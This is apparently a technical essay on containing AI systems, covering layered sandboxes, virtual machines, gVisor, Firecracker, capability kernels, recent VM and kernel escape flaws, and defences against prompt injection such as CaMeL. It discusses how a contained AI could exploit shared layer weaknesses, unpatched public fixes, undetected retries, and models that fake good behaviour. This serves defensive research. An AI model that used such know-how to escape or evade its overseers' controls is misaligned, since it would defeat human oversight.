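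In a small worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.0000336. The correct figure is 0.0037, which is 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time, even though the two were written separately.

The same formula applies when attackers vary in skill, rather than inputs in difficulty. In the last column of the table, the average chance of breaking a layer is 0.19, whose square is 0.036. Adding the variance of 0.073 gives the 10.9% shown for two layers.

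Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes every version, they all have the same author, whereas different students wrote the versions in the 1986 experiment. A container would be even worse off if the model that wrote its layers were closely related to the system inside, because the two might find the same things difficult. The contained system might then also be poor at finding those flaws, but designers can't rely on that.

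### When deliberate differences help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the authors work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if they use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one is strong where the other is weak. If it is negative, the pair is safer than it would be if the methods failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could show in advance that a real project has this property. Still, if the average quality is equal, two methods with different patterns of difficulty do better than one method used twice.

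A second layer adds more protection when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common, and layer A stops 82% of the first kind and 98% of the second, so it misses 10% overall. Layer B also misses 10% overall, and the layers fail independently within each kind. If B has the same strengths and weaknesses as A, 1.64% of attacks get past both layers. If B instead stops 98% of the first kind and 82% of the second, 0.36% get past both.

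This calculation assumes that the kind of attack is random, but a contained system chooses its own. If two layers had the same weakness, the system would use the first kind of attack every time and succeed 3.24% of the time. With opposite weaknesses, both kinds succeed 0.36% of the time, so it gains nothing by choosing. Differences between layers therefore matter more when the system chooses the attack than when attacks are random.

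Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack, and drew practical advice from it. The two best detectors don't always make the best pair, so testers should report how each one does against each kind of attack. An overall average hides the information a designer needs. A pair can't miss more attacks of a given kind than its better member misses alone, so a designer can set an upper limit without knowing how the failures depend on each other. In the made-up case, that limit is 2%.

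Two layers of the same method may be safer than two different ones if the second method is much worse. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, warn that extra parts can also enlarge the attack surface. They studied a motor controller that receives its data over three channels and follows the majority. An attacker must take over two channels to cause an accident, but only one to read confidential data. Similarly, keeping a container's logs on three servers protects them from loss but makes them easier to steal, because a thief needs access to only one server.

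### Looking for what the layers share

The rule for containers is to combine mechanisms that work in dissimilar ways, and to prefer a new layer that is strong where the existing ones are weak. The 2017 guidelines also advised mixing categories of mechanism, and the models explain why. But dissimilar mechanisms can still depend on the same thing. Rausand equates the search for coupling factors with a search for similarities, and his list includes the same software, staff, procedures and location. In a container, the usual ones are these:

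- A kernel. Two sandboxes on one machine normally rely on the same kernel to enforce their rules. A flaw there can defeat both, however different their rules are.
- Credentials. If one key opens the host, the network controls and the log server, a system that obtains it has passed three layers. Separate keys help, though Gashi and colleagues found that they can't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.
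- Administrators. A person who can change every layer can weaken every layer, whether by mistake, through deception or on purpose. A team with one wrong idea about the threat may also build it into all the layers.
- A supporting service. Layers often get their updates, software packages or passwords from one internal service, which needs a way through each of them. The container that failed in July 2026 gave way at a service of this kind.

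Diagrams of containers tend to show the barriers but not what the barriers depend on. For each dependency that the layers share, a builder can ask which layers would still hold if the contained system controlled it. If none would, the container has only one layer with respect to that dependency.

Researchers have started to ask the same question about other AI safeguards. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing an AI system to behave well, and judged which of seven adverse conditions could defeat each one. In one such condition, a model learns early in training to fake good behavior. Almost the same conditions could defeat three of the cheaper techniques, which train a model on feedback from people, other AI systems or a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai trace this overlap to the standard training process that all three build on. Techniques that departed further from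 that process shared fewer weaknesses with the rest but cost more to use.

These are two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they concern the system's own behavior rather than the barriers around it. Their reason probably applies to containers too. Layers take little effort to add when they reuse an existing component, such as the kernel, but a flaw in that component can then make them fail together. Dung and Mai also found that two techniques with different weaknesses, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations, would together cover almost all seven conditions. Whether the two can work together in practice is still unknown.

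### What the system keeps after a failed attempt

All these figures are for a system that gets one try at each layer. A real system may be able to try thousands of times, and how much protection the layers provide then depends heavily on what happens to the system when an attempt fails.

If an AI system has a 10% chance of breaking a layer on each try, it needs ten tries on average. If nobody notices its failures, it can keep trying the same layer without losing the ones it has already broken, so four layers take about 40 tries. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to break all four in a row. That takes about 10,000 runs on average, but only roughly 11,000 tries on single layers, because most runs end at the first layer. The layers are equally strong in both cases, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted tripwires as well as layers.

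The figure of 10,000 assumes that a detector catches every failed attempt before the next one. Suppose it catches only half of them, and the system keeps trying at each layer until it gets through or sets off the alarm. The system's chance of passing a layer rises from 10% to 18%, and it needs about 900 runs instead of 10,000. If the detector catches one failure in ten, the system needs only 13.

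The calculation also assumes that a reset erases what the system has learned. If the system remembers how it broke the first layer, it can do so again immediately and spend its tries on the second. It then needs only about 37 runs, 36 failures and one success. A language model's weights normally don't change during a test, so wiping the machine removes most of what the model learned. The knowledge can survive if one run leaves information for another, as happened in July 2026, or if the developers later train the model on records of the test.

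Resets also lose much of their benefit if they are automatic and the test continues. A container with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each run has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs, and training can involve far more runs. If the first alarm stops the test until people have found the cause, the risk stays close to that of a single run.

None of this helps against a system that gets through each layer on the first try, because there are no failed attempts to detect. Resets therefore can't lower the 10% floor that comes from the attacker's skill. Only a tripwire that sits in a layer the system has not yet reached and reacts to a successful break could catch it.

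## How do software sandboxes and virtual machines confine a program?

A *system call* is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data. Most software layers confine a program by controlling its system calls. They differ in what handles the calls and in how much of the host's kernel the program can still reach.

### Languages that leave operations out

The innermost layer is the programming language. A program in a *memory-safe* language can use only the data and functions the language gives it, and can't read or overwrite other parts of memory. The compiler, which translates the program, and the runtime, which supports it while it runs, enforce these rules. The exposed interface consists of the functions the builder supplies, which may be very few.

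The main drawback is that all the contained code has to be in that language. Amazon rejected the method for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues explain in *Firecracker* (2020) that many customers upload compiled Linux programs, which a language sandbox can't hold. Coding agents have the same problem, since they need compilers, command shells and other people's tools.

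A flaw in the runtime, or in any library not written in the safe language, can defeat a language sandbox. Babcock and colleagues noted that popular machine learning tools of 2017 contained parts written in C, which isn't memory-safe. They had also cited a case in which a computation in a JavaScript interpreter exploited a weakness in the memory hardware itself. An Amazon bulletin of April 2026, reproduced in Zus Health's *Severe/Critical Security Bulletins in the Last 7 Days*, describes a more recent flaw. An administrator of QnABot, a question-answering system, could get past a language-level sandbox and run any code. That code was still confined by the next layer, Lambda.

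### Making the kernel refuse

In an operating-system sandbox, a process (a running program) gives the kernel a list of the system calls it will need, and the kernel then blocks all others. Linux's version is *seccomp*. The kernel checks each call against the list before acting on it, which takes very little time.

It is hard to decide which system calls to allow. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needed 224, plus 52 kinds of specialized device request, according to a study that Agache and colleagues cite. A builder can therefore write a short list for one known program, but a list for anything an agent might decide to run leaves most of the kernel exposed. Blocking rarely used calls is still worthwhile, because other research they cite found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

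A seccomp filter can check a call's number and its simple arguments, but not data in the program's memory, such as a file's name. Linux therefore also has security modules, such as AppArmor and SELinux, which apply their rules later, after the kernel has identified the resource the program requested. FreeBSD's Capsicum instead grants access through tokens for particular files.

A flaw in the kernel's code for any permitted system call can defeat all of these, because the same kernel enforces the rules. The documentation of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, describes a program behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise".

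### Software containers and Copy Fail

A software container packages a program with the files it needs and combines several kernel features so that the program seems to have a computer to itself. *Namespaces* give it its own view of files, processes and the network. *Control groups* limit its memory and processor time, and a seccomp filter limits its system calls. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important of these for security. Developers like containers because they start in milliseconds and run ordinary programs unchanged. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape.

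A recently discovered Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail could let a program out of a software container, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), which credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, who had help from an AI tool. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 change meant to make some code more efficient. The flaw affected every mainstream Linux distribution from then on and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

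Docker (2026), which makes the best-known software for running containers, found that its default filter had permitted the operation the attack needed. The effects could also spread, because the kernel keeps one copy of each recently read file in memory for the whole machine. Docker's first change to the filter broke networking for many older programs. It then moved part of the protection into security modules, which not every host has enabled.

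The fix for this flaw took weeks to reach users. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, Linux's security team received the report on March 23, 2026, and developers added a fix to the source code on April 1. The flaw was announced publicly on April 29, and a working attack was public within a day. At that point, CERT-EU found that no distribution had shipped a repaired kernel. On May 27, eight weeks after developers added the fix, Docker reported that Ubuntu still hadn't shipped one.

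For four of those weeks, the fix was visible in public source code, but most operators did not know about it. A contained system that can read such changes, or that finds the flaw independently, may therefore face a layer that the layer's builders do not know is open. Virtual machines did better against Copy Fail. CERT/CC notes that the flaw could compromise the kernel inside a virtual machine but gave no direct way to reach the host.

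### A second kernel in front of the first

gVisor puts another kernel, the *Sentry*, between the program and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program, but it answers the contained program's system calls itself. If the program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host takes no part. When the Sentry does need something from the host, it composes a new request. gVisor's *Security Model* makes it a principle that no call from the contained program goes through directly.

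The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language, and they confine the Sentry too. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found that a seccomp filter limited the Sentry to 55 different system calls, none of them for opening files or network connections. The builder of a container doesn't have to tailor this list, because it depends on what the Sentry needs, not on what the contained program does.

This arrangement makes system calls slower. Intercepting one takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call, according to an account of gVisor's use at the Chinese company Ant (gVisor, 2021). Programs that mostly calculate are barely affected, but those that make many small requests can slow down noticeably. Programs also can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry's developers haven't rewritten.

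To escape, a system needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel. According to gVisor's documentation, the two share no code. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared no code either and still made the same mistakes, but a repeated mistake is less useful to an escaping system here because it can reach the host kernel only through the Sentry's short list of permitted system calls. The two kernels also share a processor, and gVisor offers little protection against hardware side channels, leaving that defense to the host.

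### Virtual machines, large and small

Special processor features confine a virtual machine's own kernel, the *guest kernel*, and every program that runs on it. Guest code runs directly on the processor until it tries to do something that only the host may do. The processor then pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. On Linux hosts, the hypervisor commonly has two parts. KVM, part of the host kernel, manages the guest's use of the processor and memory. A separate program, the *monitor*, imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

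The monitor can be very large. QEMU, the traditional choice, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, imitates over 40 devices and can require up to 270 different system calls. KVM adds 120,000 lines. Amazon built Firecracker to replace QEMU in Lambda, and wrote it in about 50,000 lines of Rust, another memory-safe language. Firecracker imitates only disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. A companion program, the *jailer*, puts the monitor in a sandbox that permits 24 system calls, so a system that took over the monitor would still be more tightly confined than most programs in software containers.

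An ordinary virtual machine takes seconds to start and needs memory for a second operating system. Firecracker starts running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. But it is less flexible. It couldn't run Windows without significant changes, and it doesn't support graphics or USB devices.

Firecracker relies on more code than its line count covers, because it leaves network traffic, disk access and processor scheduling to the host's Linux kernel. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges its trusted computing base. A flaw in the monitor, in KVM or in those parts of the host kernel could let a guest escape. gVisor's *Security Model* also warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, since imitating a device can take more complicated code than answering a simple system call.

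### One request to open a file

Suppose a contained program asks to open a file called notes.txt.

In a software container, a program's request to open a file goes straight to the host kernel. The seccomp filter checks that the request is on its list of allowed system calls. The kernel then looks up the file name in the container's own view of the file system, where the host's other files don't appear, and checks the program's permissions. A security module may apply further rules. If the request passes these checks, the kernel returns a *file descriptor*, a number the program uses to read the file. Host kernel code performs all these checks on a request that the contained program wrote.

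In gVisor, the request stops at the Sentry, which looks up the name and checks permissions in its own code. If the file is on the host, the Sentry has to get it from there. Originally, the *Gofer*, a helper outside the sandbox, handled every file request. By default, the Gofer now gives the Sentry descriptors for the permitted folders, and the Sentry opens files inside them itself, while the host kernel prevents it from leaving those folders (gVisor, 2023). This change cut the running time of some realistic workloads by 12%, but required permitting file-opening calls that the 2018 filter had blocked. gVisor's developers acknowledge that they now depend less on the filter and more on Linux's file isolation, which software containers also use.

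When a program in a virtual machine reads a file by name, the guest kernel looks up the name and checks the permissions. If the guest kernel already has the file's contents in memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks of data from its virtual disk. The processor then passes control to the hypervisor, and the monitor reads those blocks from the host storage that backs the virtual disk.

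With a virtual disk, the host never receives file names, so it can't apply a rule to a specific file such as notes.txt. An AI system that has taken over the guest kernel can read everything on the disk regardless of file permissions, so builders have to keep secrets off it. Some virtual machines share a folder with the host instead, which is convenient but lets the guest reach the host's file system code. Firecracker's designers left out folder sharing for this reason.

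### Imitating every instruction

An instruction-level emulator translates every instruction in software, so the contained program never runs directly on the processor. QEMU can work this way without KVM, but *Understanding the Firecracker VMM* describes the translation as slow. Babcock and colleagues found the method mainly in tools for analyzing malicious software, whose users want to watch everything the program does and can accept heavy overhead.

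Emulation gives the builder control over things that a virtual machine leaves to the hardware. For example, the emulator can supply an artificial clock, which makes runs easier to reproduce and side channels harder to measure. However, a flaw in the emulator could let the contained system run code as an ordinary program on the host, unless the builder has also sandboxed the emulator.

Emulation with QEMU removes the need to trust KVM and the processor's virtualization features, but it still requires trusting all of QEMU's emulated devices, as well as its instruction translator. It ranks as the strongest of these layers only if the emulator is small or another layer surrounds it.

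### The record from 2017 to 2026

Babcock and colleagues searched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalog that gives each known security flaw a number, and found that every major product of this kind had had a critical flaw within two years. New flaws were still appearing at a rate that suggested many more would follow. The finding is rough because their guidelines don't list the products or count the flaws. Counts would be hard to interpret anyway, because researchers find more flaws in the products they examine more.

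The finding has aged well. Between June and November 2026, researchers disclosed at least five ways out of virtual machines on Linux hosts:

- June, ITScape: KVM gave way on ARM processors. The Hacker News (2026) calls it the first public demonstration of an escape there.
- July, Januscape: KVM gave way on Intel and AMD processors. The flaw had been in Linux since 2010, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*.
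- August, Zapscape: KVM gave way again on the same family of processors. GajShield reports that the public demonstration got as far as running code on the host.
- October, PwnEscape: the host kernel's networking code gave way. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* notes that neither KVM nor Firecracker contained the flaw.
- November, CVE-2026-99312: KVM gave way on AMD processors. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers read about 127 gigabytes of a cloud company's host memory, and traces the flaw to an incomplete repair in 2022.

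Januscape, Zapscape and the November flaw mainly threaten hosts that allow *nested virtualization*, in which a virtual machine runs virtual machines of its own. Most hosts never use the code behind Januscape, and a security director quoted by SC Media says this is why it got little review for 16 years. Putting one virtual machine inside another adds a layer that an attacker must escape first, but it may make the outer machine weaker than it would be alone. Amazon avoids this problem by running Firecracker directly on physical machines.

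Firecracker has also had flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, reported one in the jailer, which is meant to confine a program that escapes the virtual machine. In April, AWS (2026) disclosed another that Anthropic had found in an optional way of connecting devices, though the default setting was not affected.

Security flaws also affected software containers in 2026. Eight days after the Copy Fail announcement, AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) warned of related flaws in the same kernel. The programs that start containers also need repairs, and AWS (2025) distributed security patches for one of them, runc, in November 2025.

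Official severity scores can mislead people who build containers. The Copy Fail vulnerability scored 7.8 out of 10, "high" rather than "critical", partly because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which a contained coding agent can do from the start.

### Graphics processors and clusters

These layers were designed for programs that run on an ordinary processor, which checks every access to memory. Graphics processors have complicated firmware and share memory with the host, but Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that these processors lacked the protections of ordinary ones.

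There are two main ways to give a contained system access to a graphics processor (GPU). The host can keep control of the GPU and carry out the program's requests, but this exposes the host's graphics driver to the contained system. Alternatively, the host can hand the whole GPU to a virtual machine. Because the GPU can read and write memory by itself, the builder then needs separate hardware checks to limit which memory the GPU can access.

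Firecracker's designers deleted graphics support from the code they started with. gVisor's developers generally refuse to reproduce specialized device interfaces, which make up most of a graphics driver. Anyone who trains models inside a container therefore has to give up some of the small size that makes the best of these layers attractive.

Clusters have a different weakness because their machines have to exchange data and the service that manages them needs special access to each one. *CVE-2026-7374*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines on clusters. A user with editing rights in one partition of a cluster could take control of a machine, and potentially the whole cluster, even if the hypervisor had no flaws.

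Repairs are also harder. To fix PwnEscape, operators had to patch and restart every affected host, because no change inside a guest could fix it. Agache and colleagues found it so difficult to keep software consistent across many machines that Amazon replaces the whole system image instead of updating it. On a connected cluster, one host that missed an update may be enough for a program to escape.

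### What a tested record can support

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) describe production sandboxes, including Docker and Firecracker, as "operationally audited rather than formally verified", and use Copy Fail to show the consequence of lacking formal verification. By 2020, Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month, with code from hundreds of thousands of customers. Like any testing, this use provides good evidence only about the programs Firecracker had run and the attackers it had faced.

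PwnEscape suggests how quickly the attackers are changing. The researchers found the flaw in three days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for less than $700 in model use, although Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* notes that people directed the search and checked the results. The researchers leaked host memory from the production systems of the hosting company Vercel, but took full control of a host only in their own laboratory. They had also run Firecracker without its jailer, against Amazon's advice, and Amazon said its own services were unaffected. A properly configured container would have added at least one more barrier.

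Defenders have the same tools, and AI helped to find Copy Fail before anyone had reported attacks with it. Each repair removes one flaw, but nobody can tell from the repairs how many flaws are left. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could probably find and fix every flaw that is easy for a person to find, but saw no reason to expect the result to stop an intelligence greater than ours. The operator of a patched, carefully configured virtual machine can truthfully claim that skilled teams have looked for a way out and that none is known. Claiming that none exists would require a proof about the code, and neither Linux nor Firecracker as a whole has one.

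## What does a capability-based operating system change?

Most of the sandboxes in the previous section start with a program that has broad access and then remove some of it. A capability-based operating system starts with a program that has no access, and the program can use only the *capabilities* that another party gives it. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one resource and permits stated operations on it, such as reading a particular file. Since access spreads only when a holder passes on a capability, a builder can work out in advance how far it could spread, whatever the contained program tries.

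### Two ways to copy a file

On an ordinary computer, a program acts with all the permissions of the user who started it. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. But it could also search the user's email for secrets to sell without breaking any of the operating system's rules.

Two Unix commands that copy a file differ in how much access they need. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` a file descriptor for each. `cat` needs only those two descriptors to copy the file, but on an ordinary system it still has the rest of the user's permissions. A capability system removes those extra permissions,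 so a program can't open a file just by knowing its name.

The kernel makes capabilities unforgeable by storing them where programs can't write. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) describes how this works in seL4, a small capability-based kernel. For every system call, the program gives the kernel an operation and a position in the program's own table of capabilities, and the kernel checks whether the capability there permits the operation. A program that tries every position will find only the capabilities it already has.

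### The confused deputy

Capabilities address another fault besides too much access. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could collect statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

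The operating system had checked only that the compiler was allowed to write to that file. The compiler was a deputy for both Tymshare and the user. It had Tymshare's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

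In a capability-based system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there. Each capability combines a file's name with permission to use it, so the compiler can't accidentally apply its own permission to a name that came from someone else. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different, not just two ways of writing down the same permissions.

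An AI agent that reads web pages while logged in as its user is in much the same position as the compiler. Capabilities alone help the agent less than they help the compiler, because the model selects which capabilities to use, and text from a stranger can influence that selection.

### Working out where access can spread

A program in a capability system can start with a capability, receive one by creating a new resource, or get one from a connected party that already has it. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

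The *take-grant model*, which Lipton and Snyder published in 1977, turns this into a graph. Write A → {r} B if A holds a capability for B with the rights r. Two rights have special effects: *take* lets the holder copy B's capabilities, and *grant* lets the holder give capabilities to B. The parties can change the graph in only four ways:

- **Take.** If S → {take} X and X → {r} Y, then S can add S → {r} Y.
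- **Grant.** If S → {grant} X and S → {r} Y, then S can add X → {r} Y.
- **Create.** S can add a new party X, which holds nothing, and S → {r} X with any rights r.
- **Remove.** S can give up rights that it holds.

In a take or a grant, S can also pass on only some of the rights in r.

Suppose a container has a program, a file service and a folder, and the same machine also runs a network service. A launcher sets everything up, gives up its own capabilities and exits. It leaves this graph:

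```
program          → {use}          file service
file service     → {use, grant}   program
file service     → {read, write}  folder
network service  → {send}         internet
```

The program, the file service and the folder form a group, and no arrow crosses the group's boundary in either direction. None of the four steps can add an arrow that does. A member can take capabilities only from another member, and all of that member's arrows end inside the group. For the same reason, a member can grant another member only an arrow that ends inside the group, and an outsider cannot grant a member anything without an arrow to it. A newly created party is on its creator's side of the boundary. Removing rights adds no arrows. No arrow will therefore cross the boundary after any number of steps, so the program can never obtain a capability for the network service.

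As long as the kernel permits only these steps, this argument holds however clever the program is, and the builder doesn't have to predict its plans.

Now suppose an administrator wants the file service to save backups on another computer and adds one capability:

```
file service     → {use}          network service
```

The file service has the grant right over the program and can use the network service, so the grant rule lets it give the program a capability for the network service in one step. It may never do so, but the graph no longer rules it out. Miller and Shapiro note that this kind of analysis can reliably show that access is impossible, but otherwise shows only that it may be possible.

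Lipton and Snyder showed that a computer can answer such questions in time proportional to the size of the graph. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved a similar result for seL4's version of the model and checked the proof by machine. They define a group as all the parties connected by grant capabilities, regardless of direction. Whatever steps the parties take, the group's rights over an existing resource can never exceed those its members held at the start. The hardest part was showing that newly created parties can't connect separate groups.

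seL4 also changes the create rule. A program can create something only if it has a capability for unused memory, so the same proof limits how much memory a group can ever obtain. In their example, a manager sets up two programs that can send each other data but can never gain control of each other's memory. The manager has to give up its own capabilities at the end, because until then it connects the two programs and the model counts all three as one group.

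### Data can leave without a capability

In the example, the administrator could try to fix the problem by removing the file service's grant right over the program. The program then can't get a capability for the network service. But it can still use the file service to store data in the folder, and the file service will send that data to another computer with the next backup.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which is what a program can do directly, from *authority*, which also includes what it can cause others to do. To find a program's authority, the builder has to trace the paths that both data and capabilities can take. Each destination on a network allowlist also adds to the program's authority, which then includes whatever the program can get that destination to do.

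The same distinction lets builders limit a large untrusted program with a small trusted one. A builder can give the untrusted program a capability for a *caretaker*, a short program that forwards each request to the network service, instead of a capability for the service itself. The builder can then end the access immediately by telling the caretaker to stop. A tripwire could also stop the caretaker without shutting down the rest of the container. Miller and Shapiro trace the design to David Redell in 1974, and point out that later authors still claimed capability systems could not take access back. Those authors missed this kind of revocation because they looked only at permissions, and the program's permission to call the caretaker never changes.

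Another such program is a one-way channel. One side can only write numbers to it, and the other can only read them. A contained system could report results through it without receiving any reply, and neither side could pass a capability through, because the channel accepts only numbers. In both designs, the guarantee depends on the small program's behavior as well as on the graph, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

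### The EROS proof

EROS was a research operating system that Jonathan Shapiro built on capabilities. In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), Shapiro and Samuel Weber proved mathematically that such a system can solve part of Lampson's confinement problem. They modeled a broad class of capability systems and showed that a new program will stay confined if it passes a few checks when the system creates it.

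A part of EROS called the constructor checks the capabilities that the new program would start with. A capability is harmless if it permits only reading, both of the object it names and of everything the program could reach through that object. Only capabilities for objects that the kernel itself implements can pass this test, so a capability for sending messages to another program fails. If all the capabilities pass, the program can affect the outside only through what it receives from the customer who asked for it.

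Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a calculator in a box. The buyer may not trust the manufacturer, but can see that no wires come out of the box. A calculation service on the manufacturer's website gives no such assurance, because it was already running and the customer can't tell what it is connected to.

The proof assumes that the kernel behaves as the model describes. In *confinement with endogenous verification*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, Shapiro (2005) said that the proof showed the algorithm to be correct, and that his group had also done "a fairly serious model checking effort" on the real code. Model checking searches the states a program can reach for any that break a rule. He accepted that bugs were still possible, but thought EROS was at least in a better position than ordinary Unix systems, which have no complete definition of correct behavior to check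 against.

The proof also leaves out covert channels. Shapiro conceded that no system can completely confine data because of them. A system can still confine capabilities, because a program that signals through the processor's timing can send only bits, and the receiver can't turn bits into an entry in the kernel's table. The program can use its own capability on the receiver's behalf, but that access ends when someone stops the program.

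This protection doesn't extend to access keys for online services, because such a key is a string of characters that anyone who learns it can use. Shapiro made the same point about capability systems that rely on cryptography instead of a kernel's tables. A builder can get the stronger guarantee by keeping the key in a service outside the container and giving the AI system a capability for that service.

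Shapiro also argued that covert channels permit disclosure but not theft, because a program that holds the data has to take part in sending it. Brian Brunswick (2005) doubted that this distinction was useful, because an ordinary bug could make a non-malicious program leak data, and Shapiro shared the concern. The distinction doesn't help if the contained AI system tries to send out data it can read.

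### Adding capabilities to existing systems

Few people replace their operating system to get these properties. Neumann and Watson (2010) observed in *Capabilities Revisited* that capabilities had seen relatively little use in general-purpose computing. Capsicum and CHERI bring capabilities to software people already run.

Capsicum is part of FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, and can also limit each file descriptor to certain operations, such as reading. It then enters *capability mode*, which it can't leave. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that use system-wide names, such as full file paths. The program can still use the descriptors it has, and if one is for a folder, it can open files inside that folder. Adapting the Chromium web browser to use Capsicum took about 100 lines of code.

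Hardy warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Capsicum avoids much of this problem because a program in capability mode can no longer use the older way of opening files. But like other operating-system sandboxes, it still depends on the whole kernel.

CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. Programs find data in memory through *pointers*, which are numbers on an ordinary processor. A program error can produce a pointer to memory the program should not access, and many attacks on software layers start from such errors. On a CHERI processor, each pointer is a capability that carries the limits of one area of memory and the operations permitted there, which the processor checks at every access. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but can't widen them. If it overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears a hidden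 mark, and the pointer stops working.

Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. CHERI does much less against flaws that don't involve memory errors, such as a service checking the wrong permission.

The main drawback of CHERI is that pointers grow from 64 bits to 128 on a typical processor, so programs that store many pointers need more memory and can run more slowly. The hidden marks take one bit for every 128 bits of memory, which is less than 1%. Programmers also have to recompile their software for CHERI and sometimes change it.

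*Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* proves that CHERI can isolate one component from the rest of a system in a simple scenario. The proof covers a specification of the processor's instructions that is complete enough to boot an operating system, which is unusually realistic for such a proof. But the specification doesn't model several processor cores running at once, and a physical chip could contain errors that aren't in the specification.

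Arm's Morello, a CHERI version of the processor design used in most phones, was a research prototype. Most commercial CHERI processors companies have announced since are for small embedded devices. The data centers that train and run large AI models use ordinary processors. Even if they switched to CHERI processors, that would not by itself control what graphics processors do with memory.

### Running AI software on a capability kernel

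All these arguments fail if the contained system takes over the kernel, because it can then write any capability into its own table. Kernels such as seL4 reduce this risk by leaving files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs, so the kernel has less code in which a single flaw could defeat the containment. *seL4 enforces integrity* gives a machine-checked proof that the limits on authority also hold for the kernel's C code.

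Software is a more immediate obstacle. AI developers depend on Linux tools and on drivers for graphics processors, and little of this runs directly on a capability-based system. Elkaduwe and colleagues expected similar difficulties with older software, and they planned to run a whole operating system inside each group as a major use of seL4. Linux in such a group can't exceed the group's capabilities, however many flaws it has. But Linux still applies its ordinary rules within the group, and an AI system that takes it over gets all the group's capabilities. The builder therefore gains a strong outer boundary but no finer control over the programs inside.

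Hardy's experience suggests that speed need not be an obstacle, since his team's capability systems performed very well. The team had feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but the systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms.

### Capabilities for AI agents

Recent work on AI agents applies the idea above the operating system, mainly against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. This is another confused deputy problem, with a web page or an email in place of Tymshare's user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which attackers who adapted their methods got past eight defenses about half the time.

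CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that doesn't rely on the model to recognize such instructions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. When the plan needs information from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a separate quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.

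The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that takes the call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

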